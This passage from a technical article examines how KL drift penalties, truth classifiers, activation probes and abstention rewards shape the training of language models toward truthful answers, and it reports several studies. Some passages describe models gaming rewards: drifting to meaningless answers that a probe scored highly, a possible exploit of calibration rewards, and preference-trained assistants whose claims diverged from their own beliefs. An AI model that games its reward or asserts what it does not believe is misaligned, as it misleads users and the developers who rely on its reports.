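|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss (GRPO) | That of forward KL at each token | Stable |

The last row complicates the earlier account of GRPO. GRPO's penalty estimates reverse KL, but the penalty's gradient pushes the policy as forward KL would at each token of text the policy has written. If every answer were a single token and nothing else in GRPO departed from the objective, training in the Yo-Yo Ma example would settle at 76% true answers instead of 83%.

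Shah and colleagues confirmed the biases on short binary sequences, where they could calculate the exact gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. Of the two stable methods, K1 in the reward did better. With Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 19% higher in relative terms on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, and 6% higher on mathematics. With Llama, they were 4% higher on the science questions and 16% higher on mathematics. These runs used an answer key, not a truth classifier, so the size of the effect may differ for factual claims.

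Checkpoints from the Qwen runs also show that less drift does not always mean a better model. The policy trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by forward KL, on mathematics and biology questions but scored lower on both. The researchers could not explain the difference.

### Drift on which prompts?

The objective measures drift only on the prompts used in training. If these are all factual questions, it doesn't penalise drift on code or fiction. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so keeping it near its original behaviour on factual questions may also protect other abilities, but the penalty doesn't require this.

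There is some evidence for such indirect protection. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises experiments in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models after several kinds of fine-tuning. The models' drift on prompts from the new task predicted how much ability they had lost on older tasks, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect prediction). Drift on the training prompts is therefore a useful warning sign. The result is weaker evidence that penalising drift protects older abilities, because a correlation across runs does not show what happens when training deliberately reduces drift. A policy might reduce its measured drift on factual questions and still change elsewhere.

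A developer can also apply the penalty directly to the behaviour that needs protecting, using a separate set of prompts. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this with six other methods. They fine-tuned models on data likely to spread unwanted behaviour and gave each method a set of examples of good behaviour less than a quarter the size of the training data.

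The goal of one experiment was to train Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while keeping it well behaved on every other subject. Bad advice stood in for any behaviour that a developer might want in one context only. About 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers were used to preserve good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data slightly increased misbehaviour on other subjects. Giving them more weight reduced it, but the model then learned less of the intended task. The two best trade-offs came from a KL penalty on the same examples and from DPO on pairs of good and bad answers. The penalty may have worked better than mixing because mixing trains the model to reproduce particular replies, which it can memorise, whereas the penalty only keeps its probabilities near their original values.

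The other setting is closer to truthfulness. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some of them, a user proposed an answer that was always correct, and the model confirmed it. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, including claims about which it answered correctly when asked directly. To counter this, the researchers used examples in which an assistant corrects mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but a method that removes conflicting components from each weight update did best. The results varied a lot between the six training runs for each method, so the ranking is uncertain.

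In both settings, the choice of protective examples mattered. Examples from a narrow subject mainly protected related subjects, and only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from confirming false answers on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with no truth reward, but the same limit probably applies when drift is measured on a few selected prompts. A developer who wants to preserve a model's coding and storytelling should include prompts for both when measuring drift.

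### Penalising drift only among correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty discourages changes in the total probability of correct answers, in the mix of correct answers, and in the mix of incorrect ones. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the policy that always answers "Paris" has a drift of 1.2 nats. About 0.9 of this comes from moving all the probability to true answers, which is the purpose of the training. The other 0.3 comes from dropping the true answer "He was born in Paris".

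*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes keeping only the part that concerns the mix of correct answers. The method, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), penalises

KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺)

where the plus sign means that each model's distribution covers only answers that a checker has accepted, rescaled to add up to 1. If the policy moves probability from false answers to true ones without changing the proportions among the true ones, this penalty is zero. The best policy therefore always answers correctly, whatever the value of β. It is the reference model conditioned on truth, which an ordinary KL penalty reaches only in the limit as β approaches zero.

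Before training, the reference model answers each prompt in a protective set eight times, and the checker picks out the correct answers, which are stored. During training, the CoKL term raises the probability of these stored answers and lowers the probability of correct answers that the policy itself samples for the same prompts. When the stored and sampled answers have the same distribution, the two effects cancel out. If the policy produces no correct answer in a group of eight, CoKL only raises the probability of the stored answers, which makes it simple replay of the reference model's correct answers. This happened in 16% of groups for the smallest model tested and 3% for the largest.

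The researchers trained three Qwen3 models first on mathematics and then on general chat. During the chat stage, they applied the drift penalties to 512 mathematics prompts but not to the chat prompts. In the table, the mathematics figure is the average percentage accuracy on three tests, and the chat figure is a score from a reward model.

| Training | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
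|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| Then chat, no penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Then chat, reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Then chat, forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Then chat, replay of correct answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| Then chat, CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

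Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical ability, and a forward-style penalty on a few hundred prompts preserved most of it. CoKL preserved about as much of this ability as replay did and scored higher on chat, but its lead shrank from 5.1 points in the smallest model to 0.2 in the largest. Reverse KL did worse than no penalty on the largest model. The researchers chose β for each type of penalty using only the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so this result may be due to a poor choice of β rather than a general weakness of reverse KL.

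The experiment does not test the theoretical advantage of CoKL that matters most for truthfulness, which is that it allows perfect correctness. The proof assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but in the experiment the reward came from chat and the penalty from mathematics. Training for truthfulness would often apply both to the same factual questions, where CoKL might do better or worse than in these tests.

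CoKL also leaves every aspect of an incorrect answer unprotected. If a truth classifier rejects a long biography because of one false date, CoKL doesn't protect the biography's grammar, relevance or detail either. If the reference model gives no correct answer to a prompt in eight attempts, CoKL discards the prompt. An ordinary KL penalty would still restrain the model in both cases, but it would also protect the errors.

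### Which model to stay close to

The most recent model is not always the best one to measure drift from. Lambert notes that developers usually choose a model already trained to follow instructions, and this model may also have learned to please people at the expense of truth.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. In their simulated shop, an AI assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a certain feature. In each of 3,600 scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or didn't settle whether it had it. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed.

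The researchers compared Llama models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They measured the association between the information and the claim with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop was 0.278 to 0.334. For Llama-3-8b, the share of scenarios in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature changed as follows:

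| What the assistant's information showed | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had diverged from those beliefs. The model did not seem to have become confused about the facts, and the researchers conclude that it had become less committed to reporting what it represented as true.

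A drift penalty measured from the later model would preserve this indifference. In the scenarios where the product lacks the feature, suppose a truth classifier rejects only claims that the product has it. At β = 0.5, the log-odds rule gives a target distribution that still makes the false claim about 22% of the time if the reference is the model after preference training, and under 2% if it is the earlier model. A lower β would reduce both percentages, but it would also weaken the penalty on all other drift.

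Using the earlier model as the reference also has a drawback, because the penalty would then pull the policy away from any useful habits it learned in preference training. The problem must also vary in size between models. The models tested were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained specifically to satisfy shoppers, and other kinds of preference training may do less damage. It would be sensible to run a similar test on a candidate reference model before training begins.

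A developer can anchor the policy to text as well as to a model. Lambert describes how OpenAI added a term to InstructGPT's objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to pre-training documents. The aim was to recover lost performance on standard language tests. This has a drawback for truth training, since the documents also contain falsehoods.

### Low-rank adapters as a limit on drift

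Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen. For each selected weight matrix, training adjusts only two much smaller matrices, whose product is added to the frozen one. Sun and colleagues trained adapters with 16.7 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as in their LLaMA model. Because training adjusts so few parameters, the adapters might also act as a drift penalty.

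Their 2023 results gave this idea some support. They measured quality by how often other language models preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With adapters, this rate was 47.5% under their standard KL penalty and 48.2% without any penalty. But the adapters did not keep the outputs close to the reference model. Without the penalty, drift reached as much as six times its level under an ordinary KL penalty.

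Adapters also seemed to protect accuracy. The researchers asked several models for biographies of 183 people and measured the share of claims that were correct. That share was 39.7% before preference training and 34.5% for a published model whose developers had trained all its weights with a KL penalty. For models trained with adapters, it was 39.4% with the penalty and 38.4% without. But the published model made more claims per biography (37, against 27 for adapters with the penalty) and had trained for a different number of steps. The researchers lacked the hardware to train all the weights without a penalty, so they couldn't make the comparison needed to show that adapters can replace the penalty.

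A later experiment shows that adapters alone do not prevent forgetting. Azarbal and colleagues taught a small Gemma model a rule for choosing a colour from a word and a point in space. They then used LoRA to reverse the rule for words naming positive emotions, while including examples of the original rule for one word from another category. The model learned the reversal and still applied the original rule correctly to the added word. In most cases, it got other words from that word's category and the remaining categories wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly before. The exception was when the added examples used random characters, which restored much of the lost accuracy.

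## How a classifier turns truth into a reward

The truth reward in the objective is a single number, and a developer needs a system that can produce it for any of the policy's outputs. Such systems estimate truth indirectly, from human judgements, documents, the model's own consistency or the activity inside a network, and each of these can fail to match the truth in its own way.

### Judges trained on human labels

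Checking answers by hand is slow. Tian and colleagues cite a finding that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per model-written biography, and that annotating 505 of them cost about $2,000. On-policy training requires a verdict on every sampled output, and there can be thousands per step. Developers therefore collect human labels in advance and train a model to predict them.

The TruthfulQA benchmark has a judge of this kind, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on labelled answers. Given a question and an answer, it predicts whether a person would call the answer true. Each verdict takes only one pass through a model. However, the judge does not look anything up, so on an unfamiliar question its prediction can depend only on what the model learned in training and how closely the answer resembles answers that people approved.

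TruthfulQA uses the judge to evaluate models. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed using a similar judge for training, but without the labels. A second copy of the model would judge whether the first copy's answers were truthful. ryan_greenblatt expected little improvement, because the model would probably learn a style of answer that looks truthful to the second copy. The post also suggested giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia, which is close to what later classifiers do.

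### Checking claims against documents

FActScore, the document-based scorer that Tian and colleagues used, measures the share of a text's claims that a Wikipedia article supports. GPT-3.5 first splits the text into atomic claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, then checks whether the article supports each claim. VeriScore, a later method, extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results.

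These methods count a claim as true only if a document supports it. A true claim therefore counts against the model if the document omits that fact, and a false claim earns credit if it repeats an error in the document. Tian and colleagues limited their prompts to people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, which makes omissions less common but also restricts training to well-documented subjects. Longer answers require more checks because each claim is checked separately.

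The alternative is to check the whole response at once, as Chen, Asai and colleagues do with their yes/no reward. Their classifier looks for contradictions, so a claim that no document mentions doesn't lower the reward, though it does lower FActScore, the share of claims that are supported. Suppose the documents confirm 17 of an answer's 20 claims, don't mention two and contradict one. FActScore is then 0.85, while the whole-response reward is 0. If the model drops the contradicted claim, FActScore rises only to 0.89, but the reward rises to 1, even though two claims remain unconfirmed.

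### The model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues also built a scorer that needs no documents. It relies on earlier findings that a large model's confidence in an answer predicts well whether the answer is correct. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims as before and turns each one into a question. The question must be unambiguous. If it were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and would look unsure of something it knows. Llama-1-7B then answers each question 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, which is the confidence measure described earlier. A biography with 26 claims, about the average for their untuned Llama-1 model, needs 520 sampled answers.

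This scorer gives consistent answers high scores even when they are false. If a model repeats a popular misconception in 19 answers out of 20, the misconception scores 0.95, while a fact gets a low score if the model produces it only sometimes. The score is also the share of answers in the largest group, whether or not that group agrees with the claim being checked. If a biography gives Ma's birthplace as Lyon, and the model answers "Paris" all 20 times, the false claim scores 1.

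To turn scores into training data, the researchers drew ten biographies for each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. They paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher score as preferred, dropping ties. This gave up to 45 pairs per person and 15 per medical question, or roughly 13,000 for each task. They then trained on the pairs with DPO. The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per answer for Llama-2-7B, on people and conditions that were not in the training data.

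| Model | Biographies: correct | Biographies: false | Medical: correct | Medical: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat, for comparison | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Trained on FActScore pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Trained on confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Both scorers reduced false claims, but only the document-based one also increased correct claims. With the older Llama-1, confidence pairs raised false medical claims from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer, although correct claims rose by more.

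FActScore was both the training signal and the main test, so the researchers also hired people to check the Llama-1 answers. For biographies, the human figure rose from 58.2% correct to 84.6%, and FActScore's from 66.9% to 92.1%. For medical answers, the human figure rose from 66.2% to 83.8%, and FActScore's from 53.4% to 80.6%. FActScore's figures were 3 to 13 points away from the human ones, too high for biographies and too low for medical answers, but both measures showed a large improvement. The check is limited because the human raters worked from the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore.

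One result suggests that consistent errors in a classifier may do less harm than random ones. In a comparison with 12 sampled answers instead of 20, grouping the answers by simple word matching led to biographies that were 84.0% correct, compared with 79.4% when GPT-3.5 judged which answers meant the same. The researchers suspect that word matching errs in a consistent direction, while GPT-3.5 could err in either. A consistent bias affects both answers in a pair, so it can leave their order unchanged.

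The training also changed the style of the answers. GPT-4 rated the FActScore-trained model as less conversational than the untuned one on 77.5% of 40 questions for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 questions for Llama-2. Some biographies listed accurate facts but no longer in chronological order. Neither scorer measures tone or order, and DPO's implicit penalty for drifting from the original model did not fully preserve them.

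### Probes on activations

A model may represent a claim as false without saying so, even when asked. A probe is meant to detect such information in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis, was an early attempt to train a model using a probe's outputs.

The method puts a piece of text into a question about whether it is truthful and makes two copies, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, processes both copies. A probe converts the difference between UnifiedQA's activations on the two copies into a probability that the text is true. The policy, the model being fine-tuned, is Vicuna 7B, so the probe measures UnifiedQA's representation of Vicuna's answers rather than Vicuna's own representation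 of them.

Macijauskas had hoped to use probes that find a direction for truth without labels. On QNLI, a dataset for testing whether a sentence answers a question, such a probe ranked a true text above a false one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A probe trained on 10,000 labelled examples did so 94% of the time, so the successful experiments used labels.

Training with PPO and an initial KL coefficient of 0.2 raised accuracy on QNLI from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version of Vicuna and from 69.0% to 87.0% for another. TruthfulQA scores rose by only about 1.5 points. "Truthfulness" here meant little more than answering yes/no questions correctly. When Vicuna answered with anything other than "Yes" or "No", the probe's score was more or less arbitrary and often close to 1, so the model drifted towards meaningless answers. Macijauskas solved this by giving every such answer a reward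 of −1 instead of the probe's score. All the runs still collapsed before one full pass through the data, and the reported results come from checkpoints saved earlier, after 4,096 and 8,192 examples.

### Rewarding a model for repairing its claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied probes to long answers with dozens of claims each. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. Their reward does not score the original answer. It scores the model's attempts to repair that answer:

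1. The policy answers a question in detail.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer. One probe on its activations locates checkable claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is false. Claims that reach 0.7 are flagged.
3. In a separate context, the policy sees a flagged claim and decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it. It then writes a short continuation that carries out the decision, which the paper calls an intervention.
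4. The frozen Gemma processes the intervention. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions, each estimating the probability that the intervention has resolved the error.

Corrections and retractions need separate probes because a good correction must identify the mistake and supply the right fact, while a good retraction only has to identify what it withdraws. The reward for a correction is the probability its probe gives, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so the researchers multiply the retraction score by 0.65 to stop the model from retracting everything. An adjustable penalty also steers the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Vague interventions and maintaining the claim both receive 0, and illegible text receives −0.2.

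The probe reads a frozen model's activations so that the policy can affect the reward only through the text it writes. If the probe read the policy's own activations, the policy could get a higher reward by changing them while its text stayed just as false.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the training data for all four probes. It split 76,849 Gemma answers into almost 5 million claims and checked each one twice with web search. The researchers kept the verdicts when both checks agreed, which left 65.5% of claims labelled as supported, 22.9% as not supported and 11.6% undecided. The probes therefore predict Gemini's verdicts and can repeat its mistakes, but they are much cheaper to use. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini throughout, although the lower figure doesn't appear to include labelling the probes' training data.

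The probes also judged Gemma's interventions better than Gemma did. Choosing the best of 256 interventions by probe score resolved the error nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. This supports ryan_greenblatt's doubts about models as their own judges, but it also suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about truth that its ratings don't reflect.

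The main result is a 58% reduction in false claims when the model runs together with its probes. The paper's counts, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction comes from.

| Setting | False claims per answer | Further reduction, as a share of the original total |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with interventions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
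| The same, after allowing for claims the interventions resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points remain if a user runs the trained model on its own. The largest part comes from inserting the interventions into the answer while the model is still writing it. After retracting a claim, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The original Gemma shows the same effect, with a reduction of about 31% using the same probes and no training. The paper's best result also uses the best of 32 interventions each time. With one intervention per claim, as in the test of the original model, the trained model's counts imply a reduction of about 57%. Training therefore adds roughly 25 points when the probes are running, mostly by making the interventions better, and 10 points when they are not.

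The trained model has also learned to give up true claims too easily. The second probe mistakenly flags about one true claim per answer. When asked to reconsider these claims, Gemma maintained 29% to 44% of them before training and almost none afterward, because it never gets any reward for maintaining a claim.

In other respects, the model stayed close to the original. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it had not become more accurate by writing less. Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training used a β of 0.02 and subtracted the K1 estimate from the reward, as Shah and colleagues recommend. But the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy after 192 of the 360 steps, so the penalty never applied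 to the full distance from the original. After training, drift was only 10% to 20% larger on false claims than on supported ones, and the difference varied a lot between runs.

Gemini also graded the final answers, using much the same procedure it had used to label the training data. The researchers audited its grades by hand, but a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could raise both the reward and the test score.

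### When abstaining beats guessing

A classifier's verdict still has to become a number, and the choice of numbers decides whether a model should guess. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a and a false answer earns −c. Guessing then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than abstaining earns if

p > (a + c)/(1 + c)

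If a yes/no reward scores abstentions the same as false answers, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. If it scores them the same as correct answers, as the reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues does, the threshold is 1 and guessing lowers the expected reward unless the model is certain. Only the drift penalty then discourages the model from abstaining on everything.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer, which makes the threshold 50%. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and used a language model to judge the answers. They also tried other rewards for abstention. The table compares the formula with their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was given retrieved documents.

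| Reward for abstaining | Guess if p exceeds | Correct | Abstained | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 (same as a false answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The results follow the order that the formula predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halves the false answers and lowers accuracy by fewer than four points. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by another six points and the share of false answers by fewer than four. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they compare the settings by the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, which is what a reward of 0 for abstaining trains the model to maximize. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer to the user, the last row scores higher,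 at 51.6 against 49.2. The right setting depends on how much harm a false answer does. For a model that should answer only when it is at least 90% sure, the penalty for a false answer has to be nine times the reward for a correct one.

The gains extend beyond CRAG. Without retrieval, the three-valued reward lowered the same model's average rate of false answers on four benchmarks from 53.1% to 20.5%, while accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. On CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, whereas the model trained with the yes/no reward gave false answers to nearly all of them. Abstention doesn't always transfer well. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. On grade-school mathematics problems, that model abstained 91.3% of the time and its accuracy fell to 2.4%. The model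 trained with the three-valued reward answered 84.6% of the problems correctly, slightly more than before training.

The formula explains a model's behaviour on new questions, where the model can't distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones. It doesn't describe the target distribution for a single training prompt. The correct answer to that prompt gets a higher reward than an abstention, so at a low enough β it dominates the target distribution even if the reference model hardly ever gives it. Suppose the reference model is right 0.1% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the target under the three-valued reward answers correctly more than 99.9% of the time. In practice, the correct answer may never appear among the samples, in which case the model learns to abstain instead.

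GRPO makes the same trade-off within each group of samples. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when false answers outnumber correct ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer discourages abstention, and they found that abstention declined in such groups during training. But by their formula, a group with one correct answer, five false ones and two abstentions encourages abstention, though less than it encourages the correct answer.

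Classifier errors shift the threshold at which answering becomes better than abstaining. If a checker recognises only half of the correct answers, a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 40% of the time and does better to abstain. Something like this may have happened when Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a rule-based checker. The model gave false answers to only 3.6% of questions, but it gave almost no correct answers and abstained on the rest. A checker that rejects correct answers when they are worded unexpectedly would have this effect.

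Graded rewards are another option, and some ask the model to state its confidence c in each answer. RLCR gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one, then subtracts the squared difference between that value and c. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model does best to state c = p, which gives an average reward of p². This is never negative, so even if the model could abstain for a reward of 0, it would do at least as well by answering. Rewarding Doubt gives ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a false one. This rewards only calibration, so a model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating a confidence of zero.

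In a long answer, a model can abstain on a single point by leaving it out. If the reward is the share of supported claims, another claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer. A model with one certain fact would lower its expected score by adding a second that is 95% likely. Under a whole-response check, an extra claim can never help. If the reward is the number of correct claims minus the number of false ones, the threshold is again 50% for each claim. *Features as Rewards* sets a similar threshold between correcting and retracting. A near-certain retraction gets a reward of about 0.62, so before the adjustable penalty, attempting a correction is better only if its chance of success is above about 62%.

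### Text that is neither true nor false

Much of the text people ask for is neither true nor false. A story about a dragon makes no claims about the world, "this is the best film of the decade" is a matter of taste, and "preheat the oven" is a command. Ideally, a truth reward would not change how the model writes such text, and a constant reward meets this goal. If every possible output for a prompt gets the same reward, the target distribution is the same as the reference model's, regardless of the size of the reward or the value of β.

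The classifiers differ in how close they come to giving stories and opinions a constant reward. A judge trained on labelled answers scores any text, including stories, but its training does not make a story's score meaningful. The Cambridge probe showed a similar problem when it gave high rewards to answers other than "Yes" and "No". Claim-by-claim checkers depend on how they extract claims. If the extractor treats a fictional dragon's age as a factual claim, the checker will find no support for it and penalise the story. If the extractor finds no claims, the share of supported claims is zero divided by zero, and the developer has to choose a value. A whole-response check for contradictions probably comes closest to a constant reward, because most stories and opinions contradict no document and earn the full reward.

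A confidence-based score could do the most damage here. A model asked 20 times for the dragon's name may give 20 different names, each scoring 0.05, while a stock name it gives every time scores 1. Training on these scores would push the model towards clichés. Tian and colleagues avoided the problem by training only on biographies and medical questions.

Prasad and colleagues extract only falsifiable claims, so text without any produces no flags and therefore no reward. Instructions are harder to classify because they often imply facts. A recipe for a cleaning product, for example, implies that the mixture is safe. The Gemini extractor extracts people, places, dates, numbers and other specific assertions, so it might pick out the quantities in the recipe and miss the implied safety claim.

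A constant reward works only if every possible output for the prompt earns it. Many prompts allow both factual and non-factual replies. Asked whether a medicine works, a model could cite a trial result or reply that every patient's journey is different. If unfalsifiable text earns as much as a correct answer, the vague reply is safer whenever the factual one might be wrong. Under the three-valued reward, giving such text 0 makes it equivalent to an abstention, so training should favor it whenever a factual answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. The developer can reduce this incentive by deciding from the prompt alone whether truth matters, and by rewarding vague replies to factual questions less than an honest "I don't know".

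## How the mixing weight trades fidelity against truth

Once the classifier's labels are converted to numbers, β determines how much drift from the reference model is acceptable for a given gain in truthfulness. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, as in the Yo-Yo Ma example, and a perfect classifier scores true answers 1 and false answers 0. Under the best policy for a given β, the log-odds of a true answer are 1/β higher than under the reference model.

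| β | True answers | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 99.0% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 0.92 |

The first gains in truth require little drift from the reference model. Going from 40% to 52% true adds 0.03 nats, while going from 83% to nearly 100% adds 0.52. Close to the reference model, drift grows with the square of the change in probability, so a change half as large produces about a quarter of the drift. Further away, each percentage point requires more drift than the last. At the best policy, the probability of truth rises at a rate of exactly β per nat of additional drift. A further 0.01 nats would therefore add nearly two percentage points at β = 2 and half a point at β = 0.5.

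Drift levels off at ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, which is the drift of a policy that gives only true answers in their original proportions. The ceiling is higher for harder questions. If the reference model is right only 1% of the time, it is 4.6 nats, and β = 0.1 still makes 99.6% of answers true. With a perfect classifier and training that reached its target, a developer would have little reason to choose a high β, since a low one would remove nearly all false answers with limited drift.

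### Nearly zero and exactly zero

As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model conditioned on truth. In the example, that means "Paris" 75% of the time and "He was born in Paris" 25% of the time. At exactly zero, the objective is the average reward, and any mix of true answers is equally good. Always answering "Paris" scores the same as always giving some true sentence that the reference model produces one time in a million, even though the second policy has a drift of 13.8 nats.

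Any positive β breaks this tie in favour of the original proportions, but a small β breaks it only weakly. A policy's score falls short of the best possible score by β times its KL divergence from the target. A policy that always answers "Paris" is about 0.29 nats from the conditioned reference model, which lowers its score by 0.03 at β = 0.1 and by 0.0003 at β = 0.001. Training noise can easily hide such a small difference. In a group of eight outputs, each with a 40% chance of being true, sampling alone gives the average reward a standard deviation of 0.17.

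β therefore has two effects, and they fade at different rates. Its effect on the share of false answers in the target is nearly exhausted by β = 0.1. Its pull towards the original proportions among true answers keeps weakening all the way to zero. A run at β = 0.001 may behave much like one at zero, even though the two objectives have quite different solutions on paper.

A run at β = 0 need not end far from the original model. Where it ends depends on its starting point, the outputs it samples and how long it lasts. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with no penalty. Over about a million sampled outputs, the reward climbed while drift rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy.

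### Binary RAR, a test with a truth classifier

Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which checks the whole response for contradictions. Their experiments show how a reward from a working truth classifier affects both truthfulness and fidelity to the original model. They started from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two open models that had already learned to follow instructions and reason at length.

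The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and GPT-4.1 selected those that called for checkable facts. For each prompt, the researchers saved up to ten web pages from a Google search in advance, and they discarded prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. At each training step, GRPO drew eight outputs for each of 16 prompts. For each output, a keyword search found eight relevant passages in the saved pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the output with them. Qwen3-32B was instructed not to count omissions as errors. A typical run lasted 2,000 steps, or about 256,000 outputs.

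Four tests measured hallucination. Two asked for long answers, one for biographies and the other for descriptions of people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. For these, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are unsupported according to FActScore. The other two asked short questions, with PopQA covering well-known and little-known subjects and GPQA covering graduate-level science. The model could reply that it didn't know, and the hallucination rate is the share of questions it answered falsely.

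Ten tests measured general ability in instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. They included PopQA and GPQA, but this time the model had to answer. Another of the tests, AlpacaEval, measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's answers to another model's, with a correction for length. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
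|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitation of answers with high factual scores | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factual scores | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

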